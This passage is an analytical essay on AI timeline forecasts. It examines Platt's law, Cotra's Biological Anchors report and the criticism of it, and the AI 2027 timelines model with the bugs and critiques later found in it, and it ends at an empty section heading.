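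*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined a larger sample of 95 predictions with usable dates. More than a third of them put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, but AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority as if it recorded whether the predictor was an expert. The mistake doesn't affect the clustering, which doesn't depend on that column. The clustering may occur because people who expect AI in two centuries have little reason to publish a prediction, and few people expect it next year.

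### The slope test

A better test is to plot each forecast date $D$ against the year $T$ in which the forecaster gave it, and fit a straight line:

$$D = a + bT.$$

If the slope $b$ is near 1, the forecast date gets a year later every year, as Platt's law predicts. If $b$ is near 0, the date stays the same, and if $b$ is below 0, the date moves earlier.

A slope of 1 is suspicious, but it doesn't prove bias. Someone who gives AI a 2.3% chance of arriving in any particular year, and never changes that estimate, will always have a median thirty years away. Laplace's rule of succession, another way to forecast from ignorance, gives a slope of 2. It estimates the chance of a first success from the number of failures so far. After $n$ years of failure, the median wait is $n+1$ years, so the median date moves two years later every year. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a forecasting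 model from generalized versions of this rule, and Epoch AI's January 2023 review of forecasts lists its median as later than 2100.

A slope of 1, where the predicted date moves back a year for every year that passes, is harder to justify in a forecast based on computation. If supply grows as the forecaster assumed, the wait shortens by a year each year and the date doesn't change. The date can move back only if supply grows more slowly than assumed or if forecasters raise the requirement, and they did raise it. Moravec's requirement was enough computation to run a brain. Around 2006, by Yudkowsky's account, somebody instead added up all the computation in the evolution of brains and got about $10^{43}$ operations. By 2020 forecasters were estimating the computation needed to train a brain-like system. Each revision had a decent reason and kept AI at least a few decades away.

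Matthew Barnett tested Platt's law on AI Impacts' collection of past predictions. Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* team, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) that an ordinary regression fitted the law badly. The fit improved when Barnett dropped every prediction later than 2100, a cutoff he called arbitrary, and the median forecast was then 25 years ahead. The fitted slope is also biased toward 1, because nobody forecasts a date that has already passed, so the earliest date anyone could predict moves a year later every year.

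It is more informative to put the same question repeatedly to the same sort of people.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Median | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, HLMI | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Metaculus | February 2022 | 2052 | 30 |
| | October 2022 | 2039 | 17 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| | 2022 | 2040 | 18 |

The line through the three survey medians has a slope of about −1.4. Three points are too few for a good regression, and most of the survey's drop came in a single year. Still, respondents who habitually answered "thirty years" could not have produced waits of 45, 38 and 24 years. The forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, also moved 13 years earlier in eight months, if both readings come from the same question. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts have kept moving earlier too. In March 2026,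 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that predictions she had made that January about software engineering already felt much too conservative.

Platt's law therefore does not describe the past decade. But a negative slope shows only that forecasters were reacting to something, and their new dates could still be wrong.

### How Cotra got from brains to 2052

Critics brought up Platt's law because the first Cotra forecast in the table was exactly thirty years ahead. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, released the Biological Anchors report as a draft in September 2020. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to share the report's main graphs widely, since its conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's official view and might contain errors.

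The Biological Anchors report estimated when a single project could afford the computation to train one transformative model, using the machine learning methods of 2020 plus expected improvements. This is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive.

The calculation starts with the brain's computing speed, which Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated at between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) per second. A middle value of $10^{15}$ comes from multiplying about $10^{15}$ synapses by about one firing per second and one operation per firing. Cotra assumed that engineers would need ten times as much computation as evolution did to get the same capability, so a model as capable as a brain would need $10^{16}$ operations per second.

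Training such a model takes far more computation than running it. Cotra assumed it would have roughly $10^{15}$ parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and extrapolated the computation needed to train it from the trend in smaller networks. The result was about $10^{30}$ operations multiplied by the "effective horizon" in seconds. The horizon is how much experience a model needs before it is clear whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This takes a second for playing a slot machine but might take years for founding a company. Nobody knew the right horizon for transformative AI, so she used three ranges.

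Cotra added three other comparisons. One treats childhood as the training run. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, the $10^9$ seconds to age 32 come to $10^{24}$ operations. That is hardly more than GPT-3 needed, and GPT-3 was not transformative, so she adjusted this estimate upward by several orders of magnitude. Another treats evolution as the training run. Animals with neurons have existed for about $10^{16}$ seconds, with perhaps $10^{20}$ alive at a time. Nearly all of them were about as complex as a nematode worm, at $10^5$ operations a second, so the total is $10^{41}$ operations. The last comparison assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

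| Anchor | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 20% |
| Genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

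The medians come from Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report, and the weights come from Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI's summary has the weights for the shortest and longest horizons the other way round.

Next comes the question of when anybody could pay. A dollar bought about $10^{17}$ operations in 2020, so a training run of $10^{33}$ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra projected three trends that would close the gap:

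- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years or so, and level off after a millionfold fall.
- The largest training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

Together, these trends increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year from 2025 on. Combining them with the weighted anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she recalled that this was roughly her view at the time, all things considered.

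Four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. Their agreement mostly reflects the growth rate, which Cotra estimated only once. Alexander found the agreement a little eerie because the requirements were so different and some of the anchors so exotic, but at 2.5-fold growth a year, a thousandfold difference in the requirement moves the date by less than eight years. All six anchors used the same forecasts of prices and spending, and five used the same estimate of the brain's speed.

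### Yudkowsky's attack and Karnofsky's defense

Yudkowsky thought that nobody should forecast this way. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that people find a comparison based on computation persuasive only because they know less about that difference. In his view, the date depends on how much hardware exists, how much researchers know, and how much hardware a given state of knowledge requires. Forecasters could graph the first but had almost no idea about the other two.

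Yudkowsky also suggested an explanation for the thirty years. When an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy mentions that the model includes a rate of algorithmic progress, Yudkowsky's character replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had produced such a predictable answer. This is a quip, and the essay's main argument doesn't depend on it, but it raises the possibility that matters most here. If several inputs are loosely known, a forecaster can honestly choose a reasonable value for each and still arrive at the date that already seemed reasonable.

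Reasonable inputs to the model could produce very different medians. Cotra's gave 2052. Kokotajlo has recalled entering the values he believed into Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting about 2030. Alexander changed the weights on the anchors and assumed less spending, slower price declines and faster algorithmic progress. He reported on Astral Codex Ten that the median moved only to about 2065, which he took as a sign of stability, but his changes pushed in opposite directions and partly canceled out.

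The essay's most specific objection was about algorithms. If the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years, then someone using only the techniques of 2006 should be able to match any AI result of 2021 with about fifty times the computation, which Yudkowsky found absurd. Christiano replied with figures for chess. Modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computation, but modern hardware would have supplied well over a thousand times as much, so hardware mattered more by that measure. He added that old chess programs cannot reach the level of 2015 on any practical amount of hardware, so software mattered far more by the newer standard. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on whether the task is old or new, and Cotra had used an old one.

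Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction. Cotra had estimated when one brute-force route to transformative AI would become affordable. Karnofsky argued that somebody would probably have taken that route or a cheaper one by then, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on the date. He thought new paradigms strengthened this argument, since researchers would switch to one only if it got them there sooner. Yudkowsky had anticipated the reply and denied that the brute-force route was known to work. He expected a scaled-up GPT to level off not very far beyond GPT-3, at about the level people then imagined for GPT-4.

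Karnofsky also thought the comparison with past forecasts was a bad fit. His own median was forty years away, and he knew people who read the same report and arrived at fifteen years or less, so not all its readers settled on thirty. He also disagreed that the earlier forecasts were embarrassing, because most people in 1988 would have said that human-level AI was nowhere in sight. If it arrives in 2030, someone who predicted 2010 will have been much closer than most people were.

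The argument about bounds is sound as far as it goes, but Cotra treated her date as a rough central estimate. She thought that other distortions pushed the opposite way, because in the short run data, testing or regulation might hold AI back even when the computation was affordable. If 2052 were an upper limit instead, it would not agree with another forecaster's best guess of 2052, but would imply that the guess was probably too late.

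Two further criticisms were about the model's structure. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected to its "ecumenical" approach of combining several frameworks and said he would have built just one. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model's complexity hid how few of its inputs mattered, and that the whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computation, would continue. Nostalgebraist also noticed that Cotra had based the forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers, and had said that she spent less time on that forecast than on any other main component.

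A growth rate can matter more than any other input in a model of this kind. An error in it recurs every year until the requirement is met, so it lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion, whereas an error in the requirement shifts the date only once.

### What growth turned out to be

By 2026 there were enough data to check the inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), also by Alexander, takes its numbers from John Crox, who had compared the assumptions in Davidson's later model with Epoch AI's measurements. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in actual computation with a 3.0-fold gain from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of computation, but had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Their main error was in expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year,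 when they improved by 200%.

Alexander writes that the two had expected 3.6-fold growth in total. This looks like a mistake, because 3.6 is also his figure for the measured growth in actual computation, and Cotra's trends imply about 2.5. The table shows how long it takes at each rate to close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, which is roughly the distance from GPT-3, at about $10^{23}$ operations, to the anchor with the most weight.

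| Growth per year | Years to close the gap | Arrival, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2041 |
| 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2031 |

With the anchors unchanged, correcting the growth rate alone moves the date from 2050 to 2031. Algorithmic progress accounts for nearly three-fifths of the difference between the annual growth factors of 2.5 and 10.7, measured on a logarithmic scale. If Cotra had estimated only algorithmic progress correctly, the gap would have taken about 16 years to close.

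Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than they would on something as broad as transformative AI. Later research found that the apparent rate of improvement can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

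This bears on the suspicion that Cotra's expectations determined the date. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that if she had got algorithms right, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable answer. Alexander replied that she had used the only usable study at the time, and that the forecast would have been far too late even if she had rounded the other way. The arithmetic mostly supports him, because with the study's unadjusted figure of 16 months, the gap closes in about 24 years. Her caution therefore added six or seven years, and her source added more. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened the forecast, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, so she had plenty of room to get an earlier date in 2020 and hadn't used it. Settling this would take more than the report, since it would require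 a record of the dates she saw while she was choosing the inputs.

The charge that Open Philanthropy needed a thirty-year answer is weaker. Yudkowsky asked for evidence on this in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025). One respondent agreed that a median of about thirty years fairly summarized the foundation's view in 2020, but noted that only one of its reports gave that figure. Davidson's model based on Laplace's rule gave a much later date, and his next model gave a much earlier one. An engineer on the later model said that its basic version existed by December 2021, long before ChatGPT made early dates more widely accepted.

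Crox updated that second model, in which AI speeds up AI research. It extends Cotra's framework and uses her method for the training requirement, so it can't be an independent check on her model.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Epoch AI's numbers bring the model's date forward to 2030. In Crox's own account, the measured growth rates only moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox then estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the computation needed for full automation from $10^{36}$ to $2\times10^{32}$. Together the two changes gave late 2028, and Crox built three scenarios around them, with arrival between 2026 and 2035 and a mean of 2030. The 2.5% is a judgment, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data and could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Alexander remarks that 2030 "matches the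 current vibes." The 2050 date also matched the vibes in 2020, and a forecaster in 2025, like Cotra, had to choose a value for a loosely known input.

None of this proves that 2050 is wrong, since transformative AI has not arrived yet. The check covers only the model's inputs, and each side was partly right about those. Cotra was right that computation would drive progress and that companies would spend enormous sums on it, which few people believed in 2020. Her range was too narrow, with only an 8% chance by 2030. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the evaluation group Apollo Research, had pointed out in 2022 that the model used single numbers for the rates of change in prices and algorithms, when it should have treated them as uncertain too. Nostalgebraist was right that one or two inputs decided the result, but had mainly suspected Moore's law, which has hardly mattered so far.

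Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, and his complaint about the techniques of 2006 concerned the input that proved wrong. His forecast that GPT-style models would soon level off looks bad, but it was never cleanly tested because developers have since added other kinds of training. Whether he was right about new paradigms is still in dispute. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason for longer before they answer. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as a paradigm shift. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) argues that it is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because GPT-5 was a large advance on GPT-4 with probably less than ten times the training computation, whereas earlier generations had needed about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. A commenter there objected that long reasoning soon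 costs more than hiring people. Either way, a forecast based only on training computation leaves out some of the progress.

The same essay criticizes Alexander's defense of the anchors, which was that the implausibly high and low ones cancel out and leave the sensible one in the middle. It compares this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth, with a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of rich aliens. Those extremes also cancel out, and nobody would trust the remaining forecast. The criticism of the method is fair, but the flaw made little difference to the median in practice, because the error was in the growth rate that every anchor shared.

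### The agreement on mid-century

Several other forecasts gave dates close to Cotra's. In February 2022 the Metaculus median was 2052, the same year as hers. Karnofsky estimated about 2060, as did AI researchers in both the 2016 and the 2022 surveys. Epoch AI's review included a model of when engineers could emulate a whole human brain, with a median of 2064. Alexander at first counted this agreement in Cotra's favor, then wondered whether all the forecasts were examples of Platt's law.

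The agreement was partly a result of selection, because people who said that every method gave 2050 were leaving out most of the explicit models. Of the five in Epoch AI's review, three had medians after 2100, one of them after the year 3000. These three used broad historical rates, such as how often economies have shifted to a new mode of growth. The two with medians near mid-century both projected the supply of computing power. When Epoch AI's staff weighted all five models by how much they trusted them, the combined median was 2089, compared with 2045 for five forecasts based on judgment.

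Those that did point there had several things in common. Karnofsky had drawn on Cotra's report, and Metaculus users were free to read it. The brain emulation model, like the report, relied on hardware trends. The 2016 survey is harder to explain this way, because its respondents answered four years before the report existed. But they and Cotra shared the field's experience up to then. Progress in algorithms looked moderate, and nobody had yet seen what a very large language model could do.

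Later revisions suggest that the forecasts' errors were linked. Between 2020 and 2023, Cotra's median moved ten years earlier, and the Metaculus and AI Impacts survey medians each moved thirteen years earlier. If the later dates are closer to the truth, the earlier ones were all wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, so together they gave little more evidence than one forecast would have.

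This could happen without any copying, since people who lack the same information will make the same mistake and correct it together when they learn it. For the survey, the release of ChatGPT between the last two rounds is an obvious candidate. That release can't explain the revisions by Cotra and Metaculus, which came before it. Cotra attributed her revision mostly to further thought and talking with people, and much less to events in the world.

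## The AI 2027 model and its weak dependence on data

The Biological Anchors report had to guess how much computation transformative AI would need. By 2025, forecasters could start from measurements of what AI systems can do, which should make it harder to accidentally arrive at the date they expected. The timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 started from such measurements, but its dates depended more on an assumed growth curve than on how capable AI was.

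### Two routes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025) predicted when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, thirty times as fast. To qualify, 5% of the company's computing budget must also be enough to run thirty copies of the AI for every human research engineer. The forecast assumed no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious disruption of supply chains. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and worked part-time at METR, and FutureSearch is a forecasting company.

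The simpler of the AI 2027 model's two methods, time-horizon extension, extrapolated METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can do until the tasks were long enough to imply a superhuman coder. The table gives the central values.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in March 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time horizon required | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
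| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that every doubling takes equally long | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 4 months |

An early copy of the write-up, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, has the same required horizon for Lifland and the same three curves, so later edits did not change them. The horizons are in working time, at 2,000 hours a year, so going from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten years takes about 16 doublings, and reaching Jurkovic's 1.5 months takes about 10. The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise between METR's estimate of 7 months for 2019–2025 and its estimate of 3.5 months for the period since 2024, which rested on few data points.

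The model ran the calculation thousands of times, drawing most inputs at random from ranges around their central values. It then shortened each wait to account for AI speeding up AI research. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and the model phased in this speedup before the superhuman coder arrived.

The more elaborate method, benchmarks and gaps, began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR had also given to human experts. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human on it, then how long AI would take to cross seven remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. Lifland's central estimates for the gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress, Jurkovic's to 33 and FutureSearch's to 75. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that this kind of forecast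 has a poor record, because people keep discovering new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had more obviously fallen far short of what superhuman coding requires.

| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgment | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

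Lifland's two methods gave August 2027 and December 2028, 16 months apart. FutureSearch also used the benchmarks-and-gaps method, and its date was about four years later than Lifland's. Changing the forecaster therefore moved the date more than changing the method. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch explained that it added another year in its overall judgment because governments might intervene, AI companies might have setbacks, or those companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority.

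The two methods also had a lot in common. One of the seven gaps was a time-horizon extrapolation that used the other method's probabilities for the three curves, and both methods used the same research speedup. When Lifland revised the shared parts in May 2025, mainly to allow for diminishing returns in software research, the time-horizon median moved 18 months later and the benchmarks-and-gaps median 15 months later. If the revision was right, both original dates were too early for largely the same reason, and their agreement was weak evidence for either.

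### Why shrinking doublings limit the wait

The curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last has an unusual property. Suppose the first doubling takes $T$ months and every later one takes a fraction $r$ of the one before. The time for $n$ doublings is

$$S_n = T(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}).$$

Multiplying both sides by $r$ gives the same series shifted by one place. Subtracting it cancels everything except the first and last terms, so $S_n(1-r) = T(1-r^n)$, and therefore

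$$S_n = T\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

With $r = 0.9$, this is $10T(1-0.9^n)$. Since $0.9^n$ is always positive, the total time is less than ten times the length of the first doubling, no matter how many doublings AI needs. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months.

| Doublings needed | Wait at a constant rate | Wait with shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 months | 26 months |
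| 10 (Jurkovic's requirement) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 16.3 (Lifland's requirement) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 30 | 135 months | 43 months |
| Unlimited | no limit | 45 months |

These waits leave out the research speedup and the adjustment for cost. They help explain why Lifland and Jurkovic both got 2027 although Lifland required a horizon about 80 times as long. The longer horizon adds more than two years to the wait if every doubling takes the same time, but less than eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last. It had more effect on the late end of their forecasts, where Lifland's 80% range ran to 2039 and Jurkovic's to 2033.

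The same formula can give the time horizon $H$ after $t$ months, starting from $H_0$:

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{t}{10T}\right)^{-6.6}.$$

The horizon becomes infinite after $10T$ months, and for later dates the formula gives complex numbers. Many useful formulas break down outside the range they were built for, but this one does so within four years of the starting date, and the forecast depends on its values just before that point.

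Fewer than half the simulations used shrinking doubling times, but these had a large influence on the median. If 45% of runs finish early, the median is reached once another 5% have finished. Some constant-rate runs finish early too, because they draw a short doubling time or a low requirement. The research speedup then brought every run forward, including those labeled "exponential".

### What happens when the inputs change

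Peter Johnson, a reader who experimented with the code, objected that the model's forecast hardly depended on the length of task AI could currently do. The most extreme test set that length to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a cut by a factor of 60 billion. The most likely date stayed around 2026 or 2027, and the model still gave a 5.8% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025.

Lifland replied that the medians in Johnson's graph ranged from 2027 to 2035, which he considered very different results. He thought it reasonable that the most likely year barely moved, because the model assumed that investment and the number of researchers would grow more slowly from about 2029. Johnson answered that the median was the main problem, and isolated the runs in which each doubling took less time than the last to show that their results barely changed. Lifland then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably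 when the horizon started very low. He had in effect fitted the accelerating curve to the current horizon, and would have thought rapid acceleration much less likely if AI had been so much weaker.

Both had a point about the median, which moved by about eight years. However, the runs in which doubling times stayed constant or lengthened must have caused nearly all of that shift. In runs where each doubling takes less time than the last, cutting the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings but only eight months, using central values. The median could keep moving later as the starting horizon got shorter only because these runs had less than half the weight. With more than half, they would have limited how late the median could be.

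Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that the 15-nanosecond result showed something was wrong. He explained that the acceleration was supposed to begin once AI reached about its 2025 abilities, so it should come later when the model starts with weaker AI. The published forecast always started at 15 minutes, so in his view the fault didn't affect it.

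The AI Futures Project later gave a similar defense, arguing that if doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a shorter starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling. Anyone who lowers the horizon should therefore move the whole curve to a later date, not just start the same doublings from a lower point. The table applies this correction to Lifland's ten-year requirement, again without the research speedup.

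| Starting horizon | Constant rate | Shrinking doublings, first one fixed at 4.5 months | Shrinking doublings, whole curve moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months | 37 months |
| 1 minute | 91 months | 40 months | 60 months |
| 1 second | 117 months | 42 months | 118 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 20 years | 45 months | 162 years |

The correction makes the forecast depend on the horizon again, and the defense reasonably explains what the curve was meant to represent. But the published code kept the two inputs separate. If METR had measured a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, Lifland's forecast wait on the shrinking curve would have fallen by less than a month, even though AI would have been one doubling further along.

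The pace of the trend mattered far more than its current level. A first doubling of 3.5 months gives a wait of 29 months, and one of 7 months gives 57. The model therefore depended on data mainly through the first doubling time, which METR's measurements had not settled. The 10% reduction mattered nearly as much and was not based on any measurement. At 5%, the wait would be 51 months, and at 15% it would be 28. That 23-month difference is about three times the effect of cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion, yet the April model fixed the reduction at 10%. Lifland gave it a range in the May revision.

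Johnson's experiment can be repeated on any forecasting model by changing one input by a large factor and checking whether the date moves as it should. The forecaster should write down the expected movement before running the model, because almost any result can look reasonable afterward. If changing one input would imply a change in another, as with the horizon and the doubling time, the forecaster should change both. Testing each part of the model separately also helps, because the date can move even when one part doesn't respond to the input.

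A date can rightly respond weakly to one input, as the Biological Anchors date did to the training requirement. But a date that hardly responds to any measurement is a sign of fixed-answer bias, and one that moves by years when a guess changes slightly just restates the guess. Modest changes to the inputs are usually more informative than extreme ones, because a forecaster can fairly say that the model was never meant for an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds. It is harder to dismiss the result for a one-minute horizon, which moved the original curve's date back by less than three months.

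### What titotal found in the code

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long review of the model and its code. Lifland checked a draft for factual errors. Besides the shrinking curve, titotal criticized the research speedup, the use of RE-Bench and how the group had presented its work.

Running the speedup formula backward exposed a bug. The formula implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. Lifland had meant the part of the speedup above 1 to grow steadily, but the code applied the growth to the whole speedup. As a result, research halfway to a superhuman coder would be 3.06 times as fast instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing this alone made the time-horizon median nine months later.

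AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted this and several other points. The group agreed that it should have paid more attention to how the model fitted the past, and that it had joined the parts of the benchmarks-and-gaps model badly. It also dropped an argument that the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it was evidence of acceleration. A shorter delay makes the trend in released models look steeper than the underlying progress, so accounting for it should lower the estimated rate of progress, not raise it. The group also admitted that a widely shared graph of the "AI 2027" trend did not come from the model. The graph was supposed to make each doubling 15% easier, not 10%, but a coding mistake prevented this.

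The RE-Bench criticism was partly about presentation. The write-up presented an S-shaped curve, fitted to past scores, that had AI matching the best human in 2026, but the code never used that curve. Each forecaster entered a range by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The group replied that forecasters should adjust a fitted curve when they have other information, and that the write-up had listed the adjusted ranges. It conceded that the text could have been clearer and that the RE-Bench step had little purpose and was partly a result of time pressure.

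Together, the corrections from Johnson and titotal and a few of the group's own moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had at first replied that the critique was not strong enough to move their overall median much, then edited the reply to say it might.

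The group conceded that its original reasoning for the curve with shrinking doubling times was underdeveloped, but said it should have given that curve a probability above 45%. One reason was that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. A time horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if finite effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the trend must steepen at some point. The other reason was that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can manage a year-long project has most of the skills it needs for a two-year one, whereas getting from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require many unrelated pieces of knowledge.

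Titotal doubted that long tasks work this way, particularly for AI systems that learn from examples, because examples of year-long projects are rare. A curve can also steepen in many ways. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points and found almost no difference in fit. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other had reached only a few months by then. The group agreed that many curves fit the data and said it was uncertain about the one it chose.

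The argument from infinite horizons is sound if such an AI is possible, but it shows only that the trend will eventually steepen. It supports a date of 2027 only if the steepening begins almost at once and at about the assumed rate. Lifland later estimated how much harder some doublings are than others, before seeing what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that the model had made progress too easy at short horizons, which AI has to pass first, compared with long ones. He considered this weak evidence, though little better was available. The group's later models reduced the problem by adding other measurements. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that acceleration matters much less when the forecast starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

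### Where the year 2027 came from

The AI 2027 team chose the scenario's date before it finished the model, according to an account that Kokotajlo put together with Lifland after titotal's critique. Many readers had assumed that the model produced the date. The team set the arrival of AGI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median at the time. He had based it on arguments about training AI to act as an agent, and on a very crude early version of benchmarks and gaps. The team then worked on the scenario and the supporting research in parallel for months. The later modeling, together with new evidence, moved his median to 2028.

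By then, setting the story a year later would have taken a lot of work without changing its lessons, so the team left it alone and put the later medians in a footnote. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the team had tried to depict what it thought most likely, and that whether this meant the median or the mode was open to debate.

Lifland estimated that the model took about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and said that almost none of the scenario's reviewers looked at the model. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, described it as a rough check that the story was not crazy. Kokotajlo thought this description undersold the research but was closer to the truth than the claim that the research had played no meaningful part.

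The model and the scenario cannot count as two independent sources for 2027. An early version of one of the model's methods helped form the belief behind the scenario, and people who already held views about the date chose the inputs to the published version. Lifland said he had tried not to tune the inputs to fit his beliefs but had probably done so to some extent without meaning to.

His own forecasts suggest that this tuning had limits. In December 2024 his median for AGI was 2032, after early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. He moved it to 2031 in April 2025 because of the published model, and to 2033 in July after the corrections. If he had chosen inputs only to reproduce his existing view, the model would have given a later date than it did. He also put his overall median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than either method gave, because he thought the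 model might be wrong or incomplete.

### Whether such a model is still useful

Writing a belief down as a model lets other people find out what it depends on. Because the AI 2027 forecast was a model and not just a statement that 2027 felt about right, people could find a nine-month bug in it and FutureSearch could replace its inputs. The AI 2027 team paid Johnson and titotal $500 each for their corrections. The team also hoped that a model's earlier predictions, such as those for time horizons, would let people revise their views before a superhuman coder arrived.

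Titotal was more worried about readers who would mistake pages of graphs for strong evidence and plan their lives around them. Titotal thought a model needs either a firm theoretical basis or a good fit to existing data before anyone acts on it, and that this one had neither. AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is betting on how soon AI will change legal work, even without naming a date. The group thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. Zvi agreed that the standards of physics were too strict here, but added that even the best available forecast can be too poor to use. He thought this model was good enough to use.

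The group's argument justifies publishing the model and consulting it, but readers still have to decide how much its date adds to what the forecasters already believed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks a superhuman coder is 50% likely to arrive by 2028, and a model then gives a date by 2028. If the model would give such a date 80% of the time when the coder will arrive by then and 60% of the time when it won't, the probability rises only to 57%. If the second figure is 20% instead, the probability rises to 80%. In December 2025 the group added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". It should have been there from the start, because readers can infer from it that the smaller increase is closer to the truth.

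Kokotajlo said the team would have rewritten the scenario if the model's results had persuaded them that 2027 was implausible. Different judgments about the curve or the gaps could have produced that result, as FutureSearch's forecast of 2032 shows. A different measurement of AI's current abilities would have mattered much less. Even if METR had found a time horizon of one second instead of 15 minutes, the wait on the shrinking curve would have been only five months longer.

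## Three methods with one date in 2026

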